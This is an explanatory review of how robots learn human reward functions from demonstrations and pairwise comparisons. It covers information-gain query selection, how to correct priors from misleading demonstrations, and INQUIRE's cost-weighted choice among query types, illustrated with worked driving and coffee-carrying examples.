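| Wide or narrow gap? | 82–18 | 0.295 | 0.211 bits |
| Two identical runs | 50–50 | 0.500 | 0 bits |

Volume removal also lowers the score of the gap question, but it gives the speed question the same score as the identical pair. The demonstration here replaces one question, since a single answer of "wide" would also have raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.9.

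Information gain depends on how reliable we assume the answers are. If we assume that people never make mistakes when the options differ, the second term is zero for those questions, and the remaining term ranks comparisons in the same order as volume removal. Setting β too high therefore makes the machine choose questions like 24.9 against 25.1 mph again.

### Tests in simulation and with people

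Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on driving, the Fetch arm, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a simple mathematical system with six state variables. They drew 100 random reward functions for each task. The machine picked each question from 500,000 random ones generated in advance, which avoids the slow search over all possible motions that had kept DemPref's participants waiting. Information gain learned faster on all four tasks. The simulated people also made fewer wrong choices when answering its questions, especially the early ones.

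The researchers then allowed the answer "About Equal". They added a number δ, the smallest difference in reward that a person notices. The chance of choosing A over B becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

with the matching formula for B, and the remaining probability goes to "About Equal". At their setting of δ = 1, the cautious driver from the earlier example, for whom the calmer run is 0.7 better, picks it 43% of the time, picks the brisk run 15% of the time and answers "About Equal" 42% of the time. An identical pair gets "About Equal" 46% of the time. Its volume-removal score is then 0.64, just below the maximum of 0.67 for three answers, so it is no longer the best possible question.

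The "About Equal" option reduced wrong answers under both rules and helped volume removal considerably, though information gain stayed ahead. An "About Equal" reply is also evidence that the two rewards are close, so the machine learned more slowly on three of the four tasks when it discarded these replies. The option also helped when δ varied between simulated people and the machine had to learn it along with the weights.

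In the user studies, which did not include demonstrations, 15 people answered questions in the driving and tossing simulators and 12 did so with a real Fetch arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule for each task, in random order and without the "About Equal" option. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005), and in driving and tossing they also saw fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart. At the end of both simulator tasks, participants compared behaviour optimised for the two learned rewards and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). This result matters most because easier questions are of little use if the robot behaves no better.

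### The argument for demonstrations first

Demonstrations are passive evidence in this setting, because the robot takes whatever the person shows. Questions are active, because the robot chooses them. Bıyık and colleagues state a theorem that, under the Boltzmann model of demonstrations, asking questions after the demonstrations yields at least as much information about w as asking them before. Their proof has three steps:

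1. The total information from demonstrations and answers is the information in the demonstrations plus whatever the answers add.
2. A robot that has seen the demonstrations chooses its questions to maximise what the answers add, so they add at least as much as answers to questions chosen without the demonstrations.
3. Adding the information in the demonstrations to both sides gives the totals for the two orders, and the total for demonstrations first is at least as large.

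Step 2 is sound for a single question. A robot that has seen the demonstration can still ask the question it would have asked without it, so on average the demonstration can't make its choice worse. The same reasoning applies to the best plan for a series of questions, because the robot can ignore the demonstration when planning. But the algorithm in the theorem is greedy, meaning that it picks the question with the highest immediate gain without considering later ones. A greedy robot can use extra information to choose a better first question and end up with a worse series.

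The four driving rewards provide a counterexample. Suppose the robot can ask two questions and the answers are always correct. It can ask about speed, about gap, or about a single style. To ask about the fast, wide-gap style, for example, it shows that run beside a middling run that people with any of the other three rewards prefer. A demonstration shows the person's true style half the time and each of the other three styles one time in six, which is consistent with the Boltzmann model.

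If the questions come first, the speed question gives 1 bit of information and a single-style question gives 0.811 bits. The robot therefore asks about speed, then about the gap. The two answers give 2 bits in total and determine the reward exactly, so a later demonstration adds no information.

If the demonstration comes first and shows the fast, wide-gap style, that style has probability 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. The question about that style alone now has an expected information gain of 1 bit, compared with 0.918 bits for the speed question, so the robot asks about the single style. Half the time the answer rules that style out, leaving three styles that one more question can't reliably separate. The robot therefore finishes with two candidates one time in three, and the demonstration and both answers together provide 1.67 bits on average instead of 2. This shows that the theorem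 is false when the robot chooses several questions greedily.

The later article withdraws a guarantee that would have limited the loss from greedy choices. *Asking Easy Questions* had claimed that a greedy series about three times as long as the best possible series would gather at least 95% as much information. Extra questions bring diminishing returns when the robot fixes the list in advance, but not when each question depends on earlier answers. In the example with 90% reliable answers, a surprising reply of "narrow" brings the probability of "wide" back from 0.9 to 0.5, which raises the value of another gap question from 0.211 to 0.531 bits.

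The theorem also assumes that the model of demonstrations is correct. Suppose a demonstration raises "wide gap" to 0.95, but the person wants a narrow gap and drove that way out of habit. A question about the gap is now expected to yield only 0.115 bits, while a second question about speed is expected to yield 0.211 bits even after the first is answered. A robot with two questions therefore asks about speed both times and remains 95% sure of the wrong gap. If it had asked its questions before seeing the demonstration, it would have asked one about each feature. A correct answer about the gap would then have left "wide" at 68% after the demonstration, which is still wrong but much easier to reverse. Merker, Walker and Bobu point out that people may under-emphasise a feature that is physically hard to demonstrate or that they are too busy to attend to, so such errors are to be expected.

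The proof also assumes that people would give the same demonstration before or after the preference queries. Someone who has just watched 15 pairs of runs may have a clearer idea of what they want and give a better demonstration. And if the robot can request particular demonstrations, demonstrations become active evidence too, so the theorem no longer determines the order.

### How much the order mattered

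Bıyık and colleagues tested the order of demonstrations and questions on the same four simulated tasks, with 100 random reward functions and one demonstration each. In the first version, the robot received the demonstration and then asked 15 questions. In the second, it chose all its questions without the demonstration, which the researchers added to the belief after each question to measure alignment. The third version used no demonstration.

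Demonstrations first gave the highest alignment throughout, but its lead over the second version was small, particularly on Fetch. The third version was far behind, especially in the first few questions. The beliefs in the first two versions included the same demonstration at every measurement, so the two differed only in whether the choice of questions took the demonstration into account. Most of the benefit therefore came from the evidence in the demonstration rather than from better questions.

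The result suggests that cases like the counterexample are uncommon in these tasks. It is weaker evidence about real demonstrations, because the one used here was the simulated person's best trajectory in the prepared questions. The researchers set its β to 0.2, ten times their usual value, because it contained no human error. If a person gave the demonstration and β had its usual value, the prior would be flatter and would probably change the choice of questions even less. The researchers also used only one demonstration, because several would have raised alignment in both orders and made the difference between them very small.

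Collecting demonstrations first therefore takes no extra effort if the person was going to give a demonstration anyway, and it helps a little when the demonstration is good.

### When to stop asking

Every question takes up the person's time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question from its information gain. The robot stops when no available question has a gain larger than its penalty. They present this rule as optimal. In their proof, they argue that if no question is worth asking now, none will be later, because returns diminish.

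The proof treats the later questions as a fixed list, which causes the same problem as before. Suppose the robot already knows the speed preference, gives "wide gap" a probability of 0.9, and incurs a penalty of 0.22 bits per question. A question about the gap has an expected information gain of 0.211 bits, which is less than the penalty, so the rule stops. But there is an 18% chance that the answer would be "narrow", and a second question would then be worth 0.531 bits. Asking one question, and a second only if the answer is "narrow", has an expected net value of (0.211 − 0.22) + 0.18 × (0.531 − 0.22) = 0.047 bits, so the robot should have continued. The rule is right to continue when a question is worth at least its penalty, because asking it does no harm on average. Its only possible error is therefore stopping too soon, which is more worrying than stopping too late when a demonstration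 needs checking.

The rule worked well in simulation. The researchers gave a lower cost to pairs that differ mainly in one feature, because people may find them easier to interpret. They set the overall level of the cost using 100 simulated people and tested it on 100 others, and the robot stopped close to the point where total information minus cost was highest. A real designer would find it harder to set the cost, which has to be in bits. The researchers chose theirs by checking when alignment leveled off, which requires knowing the true weights.

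### What the questions tell the person

A robot's questions also influence what people believe about the robot. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey argue in *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) that questions chosen by information gain can mislead people about what the robot has learned. Their example is a robot arm that has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. To learn about height, it may ask the person to choose between a run that stays low and stacks the dishes and one that stays high and never stacks them. The answer is informative about height, but the person concludes that the robot still doesn't know where the dishes go. Starting with a demonstration could make the confusion worse, because the person has just shown the robot how to stack the dishes.

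Their remedy starts with a model of how people interpret questions. If a feature stays the same across the runs shown, people assume that the robot has learned it, and if the feature varies, they assume that the robot is unsure. The model bases this judgement on the last few questions. The robot then chooses the question with the highest value of

information gain + λ × (the person's estimated belief in what the robot has actually learned)

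where λ sets the importance of keeping the person informed. In the example, the robot would show two runs that both stack the dishes. One stays low throughout, while the other rises first and then comes down.

An online survey of 50 people supported the model: participants could tell which preferences the robot was unsure about when it chose questions purely to reveal its knowledge. Habibian and colleagues then compared the combined score with information gain alone in two studies with a Fetch arm, each with 10 people. In the first, participants rated the combined questions as easier (5.4 against 4.1 out of 7) and more revealing (5.2 against 3.1). They rated the learned behaviour about equally, so there was no sign that the robot had learned less.

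In the second study, participants could stop and deploy the dish-stacking robot after any question, up to a limit of 12. The robot was usually ready after two to four questions. When it chose questions by information gain alone, participants never trusted it enough to stop and answered all 12. With the combined score, the robot didn't learn any faster, but it communicated better, so participants stopped after about six.

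The published evidence is less clear for another task, which tested whether people would notice a gap in the robot's knowledge. The researchers prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up, and they report that participants noticed this only with the combined questions. But their appendix lists identical figures for the question about the cup and a separate question about how interpretable the robot was, which looks like a copying error. The sizes of both studies are also a reason for caution, and neither included demonstrations.

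### Newer ways to choose questions

Three papers from 2026 apply information gain to harder settings. All three start without demonstrations, so they test how to choose questions but not how to combine this with a demonstration prior.

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) studies assistive devices such as exoskeletons. A person's reward depends on outcomes such as effort, which the machine can measure only after the person has tried a setting, so the system learns to predict outcomes while it learns the reward. It chooses trials by "boundary lookahead", which considers settings where the system is unsure whether the person would prefer them to the current one. It estimates how much each possible trial would reduce its uncertainty about those settings, including their outcomes.

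With 30 simulated users and eight outcomes, they counted the comparisons needed before the system predicted preferences with 10% error:

| Rule for choosing trials | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| Random | 958 |
| Information gain | 563 |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 |

These numbers are much higher than DemPref's partly because the reward can be nonlinear and the test includes pairs that are almost equally good. On a test without the closest pairs, boundary lookahead needed only about 50 comparisons. Information gain did worse than random choice at the highest number of outcomes tested. Park and Collins attribute this to disagreement between candidate rewards in regions with little data, which leads the rule to choose questions there even though the answers don't help predict preferences elsewhere. Their system has not yet been tried on people, but the result is a reason not to assume that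 the most informative question is always the best one to ask.

Information gain is harder to compute when the reward is a neural network, because the calculation needs samples from the belief over reward weights, and even a small network has thousands of weights. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) restricts the belief to 200 directions in which the weights can change. After each answer, it updates the belief with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for revising an approximately bell-shaped belief. Across 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, the method predicted preferences as well as or better than four alternatives, and it ran about five times as fast as training a group of five networks.

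Zhou and Biyik also tried three selection rules with all five methods. Information gain was the only rule that never did worse than random questions. A formula generated the answers in these tests. When they used answers from many human annotators instead, none of the methods predicted those answers well, which they attribute to differences between the annotators' preferences. Their method assumes that everyone answering has the same reward.

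A robot can also learn more by changing the situation it asks about. In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the robot draws several different reward weights from its belief, plans the best run for each, and shows the pair of runs with the highest information gain. An outer search changes the simulated environment, for example by moving objects on a table or replacing grass with gravel, to find the environment that gives the most informative pair. This lets the robot learn about features that never vary in a fixed environment.

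In a study with 25 people and six questions per task, the median correlation between the learned and true rewards with CRED was 0.97 for carrying a cup across a table and 0.78 for navigation. With random runs in random environments, it was 0.75 and 0.57, although the difference on the table task was not statistically significant. Participants reported less mental effort with CRED. The researchers told participants which behaviour to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics, so the study tested how well the robot recovered an assigned preference rather than a personal one.

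In all its experiments, CRED began with a uniform belief. A demonstration prior would focus its candidate runs on the rewards the demonstration supports. The robot should then need fewer questions after a good demonstration, but after a misleading one it might rarely propose the run the person wants.

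## Correcting a misleading demonstration with targeted questions

A prior built from demonstrations inherits their mistakes. If the person neglected a feature while demonstrating, the robot may be nearly sure of the wrong reward weight before it asks anything. Choosing questions by information gain then leads it away from the feature it has misunderstood. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) propose correcting the prior before the first question. The robot identifies which features the demonstrations neglected, discards what it inferred about them, and tells the person what to look at when comparing runs. In simulation, the corrected prior led to 13.0% more reward than the ordinary demonstration prior after five questions.

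### The arithmetic of a wrong prior

The passenger in the earlier example wants either a wide or a narrow gap to other cars and answers correctly 90% of the time. If a careless demonstration leads the robot to put a probability of 0.9 on the wrong value, the odds are 9 to 1 against the right one. A correct answer multiplies the odds of the right value by 9, which only returns the robot's belief to 0.5, where it would have started without the demonstration.

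| Probability of the wrong value at the start | Probability of the right value after one correct answer | After two correct answers | Expected information gain of the first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.531 bits |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.211 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.025 bits |

Correcting a misleading demonstration takes extra answers, and the robot may never ask about the feature because the expected gain from asking is low.

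When a person ignores a feature, the robot does better to discard the demonstration's evidence about that feature, even though the demonstration may point the right way by luck, perhaps half the time. Suppose the demonstration leaves the robot with probability 0.9 on one of two values. The robot then asks one question, which the person answers correctly 90% of the time, and acts on the likelier value, picking at random if they tie. It ends up right 95% of the time if the demonstration pointed the right way and 45% of the time if it didn't, which averages 70% if both cases are equally likely. A robot that ignores the demonstration and relies on the answer is right 90% of the time.

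More demonstrations from the same distracted person may not help. In Palan and colleagues' simulated Fetch task, three demonstrations gave worse results than one.

### How neglect passes for indifference

An earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), explains where these errors come from. Its example is a person teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and the arm passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The person does want the cup kept away from the laptop, but someone who didn't care about the laptop could have given the same demonstrations.

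The paper describes this with a separate rationality coefficient for each feature:

P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(β₁w₁Φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂Φ₂(ξ) + …)

If β is 0 for the distance to the laptop, the weight on that distance drops out of the formula. The demonstrations are then equally likely whatever the weight is, so they carry no evidence about it.

A robot that uses the same β for every feature draws a firm conclusion from the same data. Suppose the arm can pass the laptop at a distance of −1, 0 or 1 relative to the average, and the weight on distance is equally likely at first to be −1, 0 or 1. Someone who pays no attention to the laptop gives nine demonstrations, three at each distance. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model gives a weight of 0 a probability of 0.89, so the robot infers with high confidence that the person doesn't care about the distance. With β = 0 for this feature, each weight keeps its probability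 of one third.

Comparisons are a natural way to correct a misleading demonstration. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, they can be more informative than demonstrations when people act very suboptimally, even if the rationality parameter β is the same for both. Someone who can't attend to four things while guiding a robot arm may still notice the laptop when watching two finished runs.

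Lowering one overall β would be a less precise remedy. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) estimates a single β along with the weights to detect when the person cares about something missing from the robot's list of features. A low estimate indicates that none of the robot's candidate rewards explains what the person did. If the feature is on the list and the person merely neglected it, a low overall β would make the robot discount the whole demonstration, including the parts the person controlled carefully. Coefficients for each feature avoid this, but they can't reveal a feature missing from the list.

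### Sorting the features

The repair requires classifying every feature as well taught, neglected or irrelevant. *Asking Smarter Questions* takes this classification as an input, and the earlier paper provides a way to find the neglected features.

The robot infers which features a person neglected from how much each feature varies across their demonstrations. A feature the person is controlling tends to have similar values every time, while one they ignore varies widely. What counts as wide variation depends on the feature, so Merker and colleagues first simulate demonstrators for every possible combination of features a person might attend to. They repeatedly draw ten of these demonstrations and record the variance of each feature. This gives two reference distributions per feature, one for demonstrators who control it and one for those who don't. Using these distributions, the robot picks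 the set of neglected features that best explains the variances in the person's demonstrations.

Wide variation can also mean that the person is indifferent to a feature, so the robot asks instead of assuming that the person cares. Mistaking an untaught feature for a well-taught one is harder to catch. According to the paper, a feature can go untaught because the training setup hardly lets it vary, for instance when an obstacle sits at the edge of the workspace. Such a feature would have a low variance, so the test would tend to class it as well taught. The test also treats the variances as independent, although features such as the distances to two neighbouring objects often vary together.

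To decide whether a feature belongs in the irrelevant group, the researchers ask the language model GPT-5.2 ten times whether a typical person would consider it necessary for the task, and they take the majority answer. They instruct the model to answer no when the relevance is unclear. This works well for a feature like the distance between a coffee cup and a marker pen. But if someone has an unusual wish, such as keeping coffee away from the fruit bowl, the robot may treat the distance to the bowl as irrelevant before asking any questions.

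### The block-wise prior

The robot summarises its belief after the demonstrations as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a mean for each weight and a matrix that records how uncertain the weights are and how they vary together. It then edits this summary group by group:

1. For well-taught features, it keeps what the demonstrations taught.
2. For neglected features, it removes the demonstrations' evidence, so the weight can take any value that the cap on the length of w allows.
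3. For irrelevant features, it centres the weight on 0 with a narrow spread.

The spread in step 3 depends on the vote. The robot takes the median precision (1 divided by the variance) of the well-taught weights and multiplies it by the share of GPT-5.2's answers that called the feature irrelevant. If the vote is unanimous, the robot holds the weight near zero as firmly as the demonstrations hold a typical well-taught weight. If the vote is six to four for irrelevant, the robot still uses 60% of that precision.

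A hypothetical coffee task with three features shows how this changes the choice of questions. Each question compares two runs that differ by 5 units in one feature and match in the others, and the person answers with β = 1.

| Feature | Weight after the demonstrations | Weight after editing | Value of a question before editing | Value after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the person (well taught) | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.01 bits | 0.01 bits |
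| Distance to the laptop (neglected) | 0 ± 0.1 | Anywhere from −0.8 to 0.8 | 0.04 bits | 0.45 bits |
| Distance to an apple (irrelevant) | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0.1 | 0.03 bits | 0.04 bits |

Before the edit, a question about the laptop has barely more expected information gain than one about the apple. Afterwards, it has about eleven times as much. The rule still selects questions by information gain, but the belief now contains real uncertainty about the laptop, which questions about the laptop can reduce.

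### Telling people what to attend to

A question about distance to the laptop can produce an answer that reflects other preferences, because real trajectories differ in several features at once. Suppose the true weights are 0.5 for distance to the laptop and 0.7 for keeping the cup upright. One run passes 2 units further from the laptop than the other but scores 2 units lower on uprightness. Its reward relative to the other run is 1.0 − 1.4 = −0.4, so with β = 1 the person picks it only 40% of the time, even though they want more distance. If they judged distance alone, they would pick it 73% of the time.

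Merker and colleagues therefore attach an explanation to each question. The robot names the feature it is uncertain about and asks the person to focus on it when comparing the runs. The simulated person's answers depend only on the named features.

Real people may not consider only the feature they are asked about. In the example, a person who hears the request but still weighs everything will usually pick the run closer to the laptop, and a robot that assumes they looked only at the laptop will take this as evidence that they prefer being near it. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns that when the assumed model of the answers is wrong, expected information gain can favour questions that only seem informative. It proposes choosing questions by their worst-case value over a limited range of errors in the model. That would protect against undiagnosed mistakes, whereas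 the block-wise prior corrects one particular mistake that the robot has inferred.

Even if the person complies perfectly, answers about the laptop alone don't teach the robot how to balance the laptop against everything else. As these answers accumulate, the laptop's weight grows, and the cap on the total length of w leaves less room for the other weights. If the laptop's weight reaches 0.9, the combined length of the rest can be at most 0.44, however well the person taught them.

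### Tests with simulated people

The researchers tested the method in two simulated scenes, each with a robot arm, four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. In the coffee scene, the arm has to keep the cup upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and a person. In the stove scene, it carries a sharp utensil near a person, a stove and a ceiling rack, and the direction the utensil points also matters. A simulated demonstrator gave 10 demonstrations while ignoring one or two of the relevant features. The researchers tested every such choice of ignored features in both scenes, for a total of 20 configurations, and ran each with five random seeds.

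The robot's score was the true reward of the 20 test trajectories that its learned weights ranked highest, relative to the range of true rewards available. This score measures the quality of the behaviour, so it avoids the main weakness of the alignment metric.

The standard method combined an ordinary demonstration prior with information gain, much as Bıyık and colleagues do. Averaged over all 20 configurations, the block-wise prior scored 13.0% higher than this method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the person and the direction of the point.

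Several variants help show where the gain comes from. Correcting only the irrelevant features improved on the standard method but did less well than the full edit. Another variant, which kept the ordinary prior but chose questions specifically to reveal the neglected weights, also learned more slowly than the block-wise prior. This fits the arithmetic above, since a bad prior can make a robot discount the answer even when it asks the right question. Replacing the ordinary belief with its Gaussian summary, without any editing, made results worse than the standard method, so the editing also had to offset that loss.

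Setting β to 0 for the neglected features and recomputing the belief from the demonstrations might avoid the loss altogether, because it would remove the same evidence without a Gaussian summary. None of the ten methods the paper compares does this.

Mistakes in sorting the features reduced the gain. In some configurations, such as the coffee scene in which the demonstrations had neglected the cup's height above the table, the robot classed a well-taught feature as neglected and discarded what it had learned about it. It then did worse at first than a version given the correct sorting, and needed answers to relearn that feature. The damage could last longer if the robot classed a neglected feature as well taught, which would preserve the misleading belief, or a relevant feature as irrelevant, which would pull its weight towards zero.

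The explanations had mixed effects. When the demonstrations had neglected two features, adding explanations to the block-wise prior made little difference. With one neglected feature, the reward peaked after a few questions and then declined, as one would expect if the growing weight shrinks the others. With the ordinary prior, the reward levelled off lower with explanations than without them. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the robot becomes more certain, but they have not worked out when to do so or tested whether changing the instruction would confuse people.

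All ten methods start from demonstrations, including the one that asks random questions. The results therefore show that the repair makes flawed demonstrations more useful, but not how many fewer questions the robot needs than if it had started with no demonstrations. This missing comparison matters most when the person has neglected a lot, because the robot then erases much of what the demonstrations taught.

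The researchers also tested the learned behaviour on a real Franka arm carrying a knife in a kitchen with a stove and a cat, after doing all the learning in a simulated copy. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat or the stove, the arm trained with the standard method still carried the knife too close to the neglected object after ten questions. With the block-wise prior, the arm kept the knife away in both cases. The two methods gave similar results when the neglected feature was the direction of the blade, because the prepared trajectories contained many different blade angles and so gave even the standard method plenty of useful comparisons.

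### The study with twelve people

Twelve people then answered questions in the coffee scene under four conditions, which used either the ordinary or the block-wise prior, each with and without explanations. In each condition they answered 10 comparisons in which the laptop was the neglected feature and 10 in which the person was, so each participant gave 80 answers. The researchers told them the four objectives in advance and showed them three good runs.

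Changing the prior and adding explanations both improved the reward after ten questions (main effects F(1, 11) = 126.68 and F(1, 11) = 71.92, respectively; p < 0.001 for each). Each change alone improved on the ordinary prior without explanations by about the same amount. Combining them produced the best results, with a gain larger than the sum of the two separate gains (p = 0.002 for the interaction).

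These effects are very consistent for such a small group, partly because of the design. The demonstrations came from a simulated demonstrator who ignored the chosen feature, not from the participants. Each task used one fixed set, so everyone started from the same flawed belief. The robot also received the correct sorting of features in every condition. The study therefore tests the repair only after a perfect diagnosis and on two sets of simulated demonstrations. It doesn't show whether the robot can diagnose real people's lapses well enough for the repair to help, or whether people would benefit as much if they taught their own preferences instead of the four assigned objectives.

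The success of the explanations is harder to reconcile with the simulations, in which explanations with the ordinary prior eventually hindered learning. Ten questions may be too few for the decline to appear. People told to focus on the laptop may also have paid some attention to the tilting cup, and so continued to provide information about the balance between the two.

Participants found the questions easier (p = 0.002) and understood their purpose better (p = 0.026) when the robot explained them. Their workload ratings fell from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. The block-wise prior alone made the questions better targeted but changed none of these ratings. Habibian and colleagues addressed the same problem by changing the questions themselves, which reduced information gain somewhat, whereas adding an explanation leaves the question unchanged.

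Explanations did not make participants feel that the questions covered the task better, and their rankings of the four conditions showed no significant preference. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest, and another liked balancing the features without guidance.

### Asking for better demonstrations instead

*Robots That Know What to Ask* responds to the same diagnosis by requesting more demonstrations. The robot tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, and the person demonstrates again with that feature in mind. The robot then fits one set of weights to both batches. For the original demonstrations, it gives the neglected feature a low β and the other features a high one, and for the new demonstrations it does the reverse.

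In simulation, this recovered the reward faster than requesting demonstrations about random features. Neglecting a feature is not always harmful, however. Runs that did well on the other three features often did well on the cup's height above the table too, so the benefit was smaller when the original demonstrations had neglected height.

Merker and colleagues also tested the method with 12 people guiding a real Franka arm by hand. Participants gave three extra demonstrations per task under each of three conditions: after an explanation, after watching the robot's current attempt, and with no guidance. With the full range of rewards scaled to 1, the extra demonstrations raised the reward by 0.021 after explanations but lowered it by 0.016 after the robot's attempt and by 0.018 with no guidance.

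The improvement depended on the two sets of β values. Without them, even the explained demonstrations lowered the reward by 0.017. When the researchers applied them in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. People who received the explanation did control the unnamed features less tightly in their demonstrations, but much of the explanation's value was that it justified the robot's assumption about what they had been attending to.

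People also interpreted the wording of the robot's request differently. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance and came closer than before, while others stayed as far away as they could. These demonstrations shift the weight on that distance in opposite directions. Comparisons should reduce this problem because the person only has to judge the distances shown, not turn the robot's request into a movement.

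Comparisons are also less physically demanding. Merker and colleagues compared workload ratings for their explained comparisons with those for the explained demonstrations in the earlier study. Physical demand averaged 3.8 out of 100 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations (p = 0.002). Overall workload averaged 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, but the difference was not significant, and it shrank to 20.1 against 22.7 when physical demand was excluded. The ratings come from separate groups of 12 people who did different amounts of work, 10 comparisons per task in one study and three demonstrations in the other. The results support the claim that clicking takes less physical effort than demonstrating, but they leave open whether it takes less time or thought to reach an equally good reward.

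A person could also just say what matters. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), each demonstration comes with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", and a language model marks which parts of the scene the instruction concerns. Training then penalises the reward model, a neural network, for changing its output when the other parts change. If the instruction is only "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the person was avoiding. The method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier methods that use language. But someone who forgets about the laptop while demonstrating may also forget to mention it, and the variance test could still detect that kind of lapse.

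## INQUIRE: choosing between another demonstration and a comparison

In the methods so far, the order is fixed in advance, with all the demonstrations before the comparisons. A robot that can request a demonstration at any time has to decide before each request whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) has the robot decide by estimating how much it would learn from each. In most of the paper's simulations, the robot asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons, which is similar to the order set by hand in DemPref.

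### One scale for four kinds of help

INQUIRE can request a demonstration, a comparison, a correction or a verdict. In a correction, the person improves the robot's run. In a verdict, the person calls a single run good or bad. To put all four on one scale, INQUIRE treats every reply as a choice that accepts some runs and rejects others.

| Request | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The run the person shows | Every other run from the same start |
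| Comparison | The run the person picks | The other run |
| Correction | The changed run | The robot's original run |
| Verdict of "good" | The robot's run | Every other run from the same start |

A verdict of "bad" swaps the last two entries. The basic model of a reply is then

P(reply | w) = Σ exp(β w·Φ(ξ)) over accepted runs / Σ exp(β w·Φ(ξ)) over accepted and rejected runs

This is the Bradley–Terry formula for a comparison and the full Boltzmann model for a demonstration, including the sum that DemPref leaves out. INQUIRE can compute that sum because it replaces the continuum of possible runs with a random sample.

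Before each request, the robot goes through three steps:

1. It samples runs from its current starting state.
2. For each kind of help, it finds the request with the highest expected information gain. For comparisons, this means searching the pairs of sampled runs. There is only one possible demonstration request, because the robot can't choose the starting state.
3. It compares the best request of each kind and makes the one with the highest score.

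The robot therefore chooses the type and content of its request together. A comparison can provide at most 1 bit of information, while a demonstration chosen from 1,000 sampled runs could in principle provide almost 10. But the expected gain from a demonstration falls as the robot gets better at predicting what the person will show.

The scale's accuracy depends on the models used to compute it. Fitzgerald and colleagues set β to 20 for every kind of reply, whereas DemPref treats answers as fifty times as sensitive to reward as demonstrations. If people demonstrate less reliably than they answer, INQUIRE will request too many demonstrations. INQUIRE also draws its sample weights from an optimiser that starts at random points and stops early, so their spread depends partly on the stopping rule, which makes the "bits" approximate.

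The printed formula for corrections compares each possible correction only with the robot's original run, so the probabilities of all the corrections can add up to far more than 1, which inflates the expected gain from corrections. The code may differ from this formula, since the robot passed over corrections in three of the four tasks when all requests had equal costs.

### Cost per bit

A demonstration usually takes more time and effort than a comparison, so INQUIRE can adjust for cost:

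score = expected information gain / log(cost)

Fitzgerald and colleagues use illustrative costs of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a verdict. Because the formula divides by the logarithm of the cost, a demonstration needs only 1.3 times the information of a comparison to get the same score, even though its cost is twice as high. This ratio also depends on the units, and multiplying both costs by ten lowers it to 1.15. A cost of exactly 1 makes the formula divide by zero. Dividing by the cost itself avoids both problems and gives the information gained per second or per unit of effort.

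An invented example shows how the better choice can change. As in the earlier example, the passenger prefers one of four equally likely styles, each a combination of speed and gap, and answers comparisons correctly 90% of the time. A comparison takes 20 seconds. A demonstration takes 40 seconds and shows the passenger's preferred style with probability 0.85 and each of the other three with probability 0.05. Errors in one reply don't affect the next.

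| Stage | Demonstration | Best comparison | Longest a demonstration can take and still be the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 1.15 bits | 0.53 bits | 2.17 times as long as a comparison |
| After one demonstration | 0.42 bits | 0.29 bits | 1.45 times as long as a comparison |

Since a demonstration takes twice as long as a comparison, the robot should start with a demonstration and then switch to comparisons. The best comparison at the second stage is between a run in the style the passenger has just shown and a middling run.

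The robot should start with a comparison if a demonstration takes a minute. It should also do so if a demonstration takes 40 seconds but the passenger shows the right style only 70% of the time, with the errors spread evenly, because the demonstration then provides only 0.64 bits. Under INQUIRE's logarithmic formula, with time measured in seconds, the robot would instead ask for a second demonstration, because a demonstration needs to provide only 1.23 times as much information as a comparison.

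The choice also depends on whether the designer measures the user's effort by time or by physical demand. Merker and colleagues report ratings in which demonstrations were about eight times as physically demanding as comparisons. If the example used that ratio, the robot should ask for comparisons from the start, whereas the times in seconds favour a demonstration first.

### What INQUIRE asked for

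Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four simulated tasks, with ten runs of 20 requests each. The robot had to learn eight weights in a simple control problem, four in Lunar Lander and four in a task of spacing toppings evenly over the left half of a pizza. In the fourth, it estimated a list of eight weights directly. This task excluded demonstrations because one would have revealed the answer.

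With equal costs, the robot requested one demonstration and then comparisons in each of the first three tasks, with an occasional further demonstration in Lunar Lander. In the direct estimation task, it requested corrections for the first 14 to 18 rounds and then comparisons. With the illustrative costs, it requested more verdicts, which had the lowest cost. It requested them early in the control problem, midway through direct estimation and at intervals throughout Lunar Lander.

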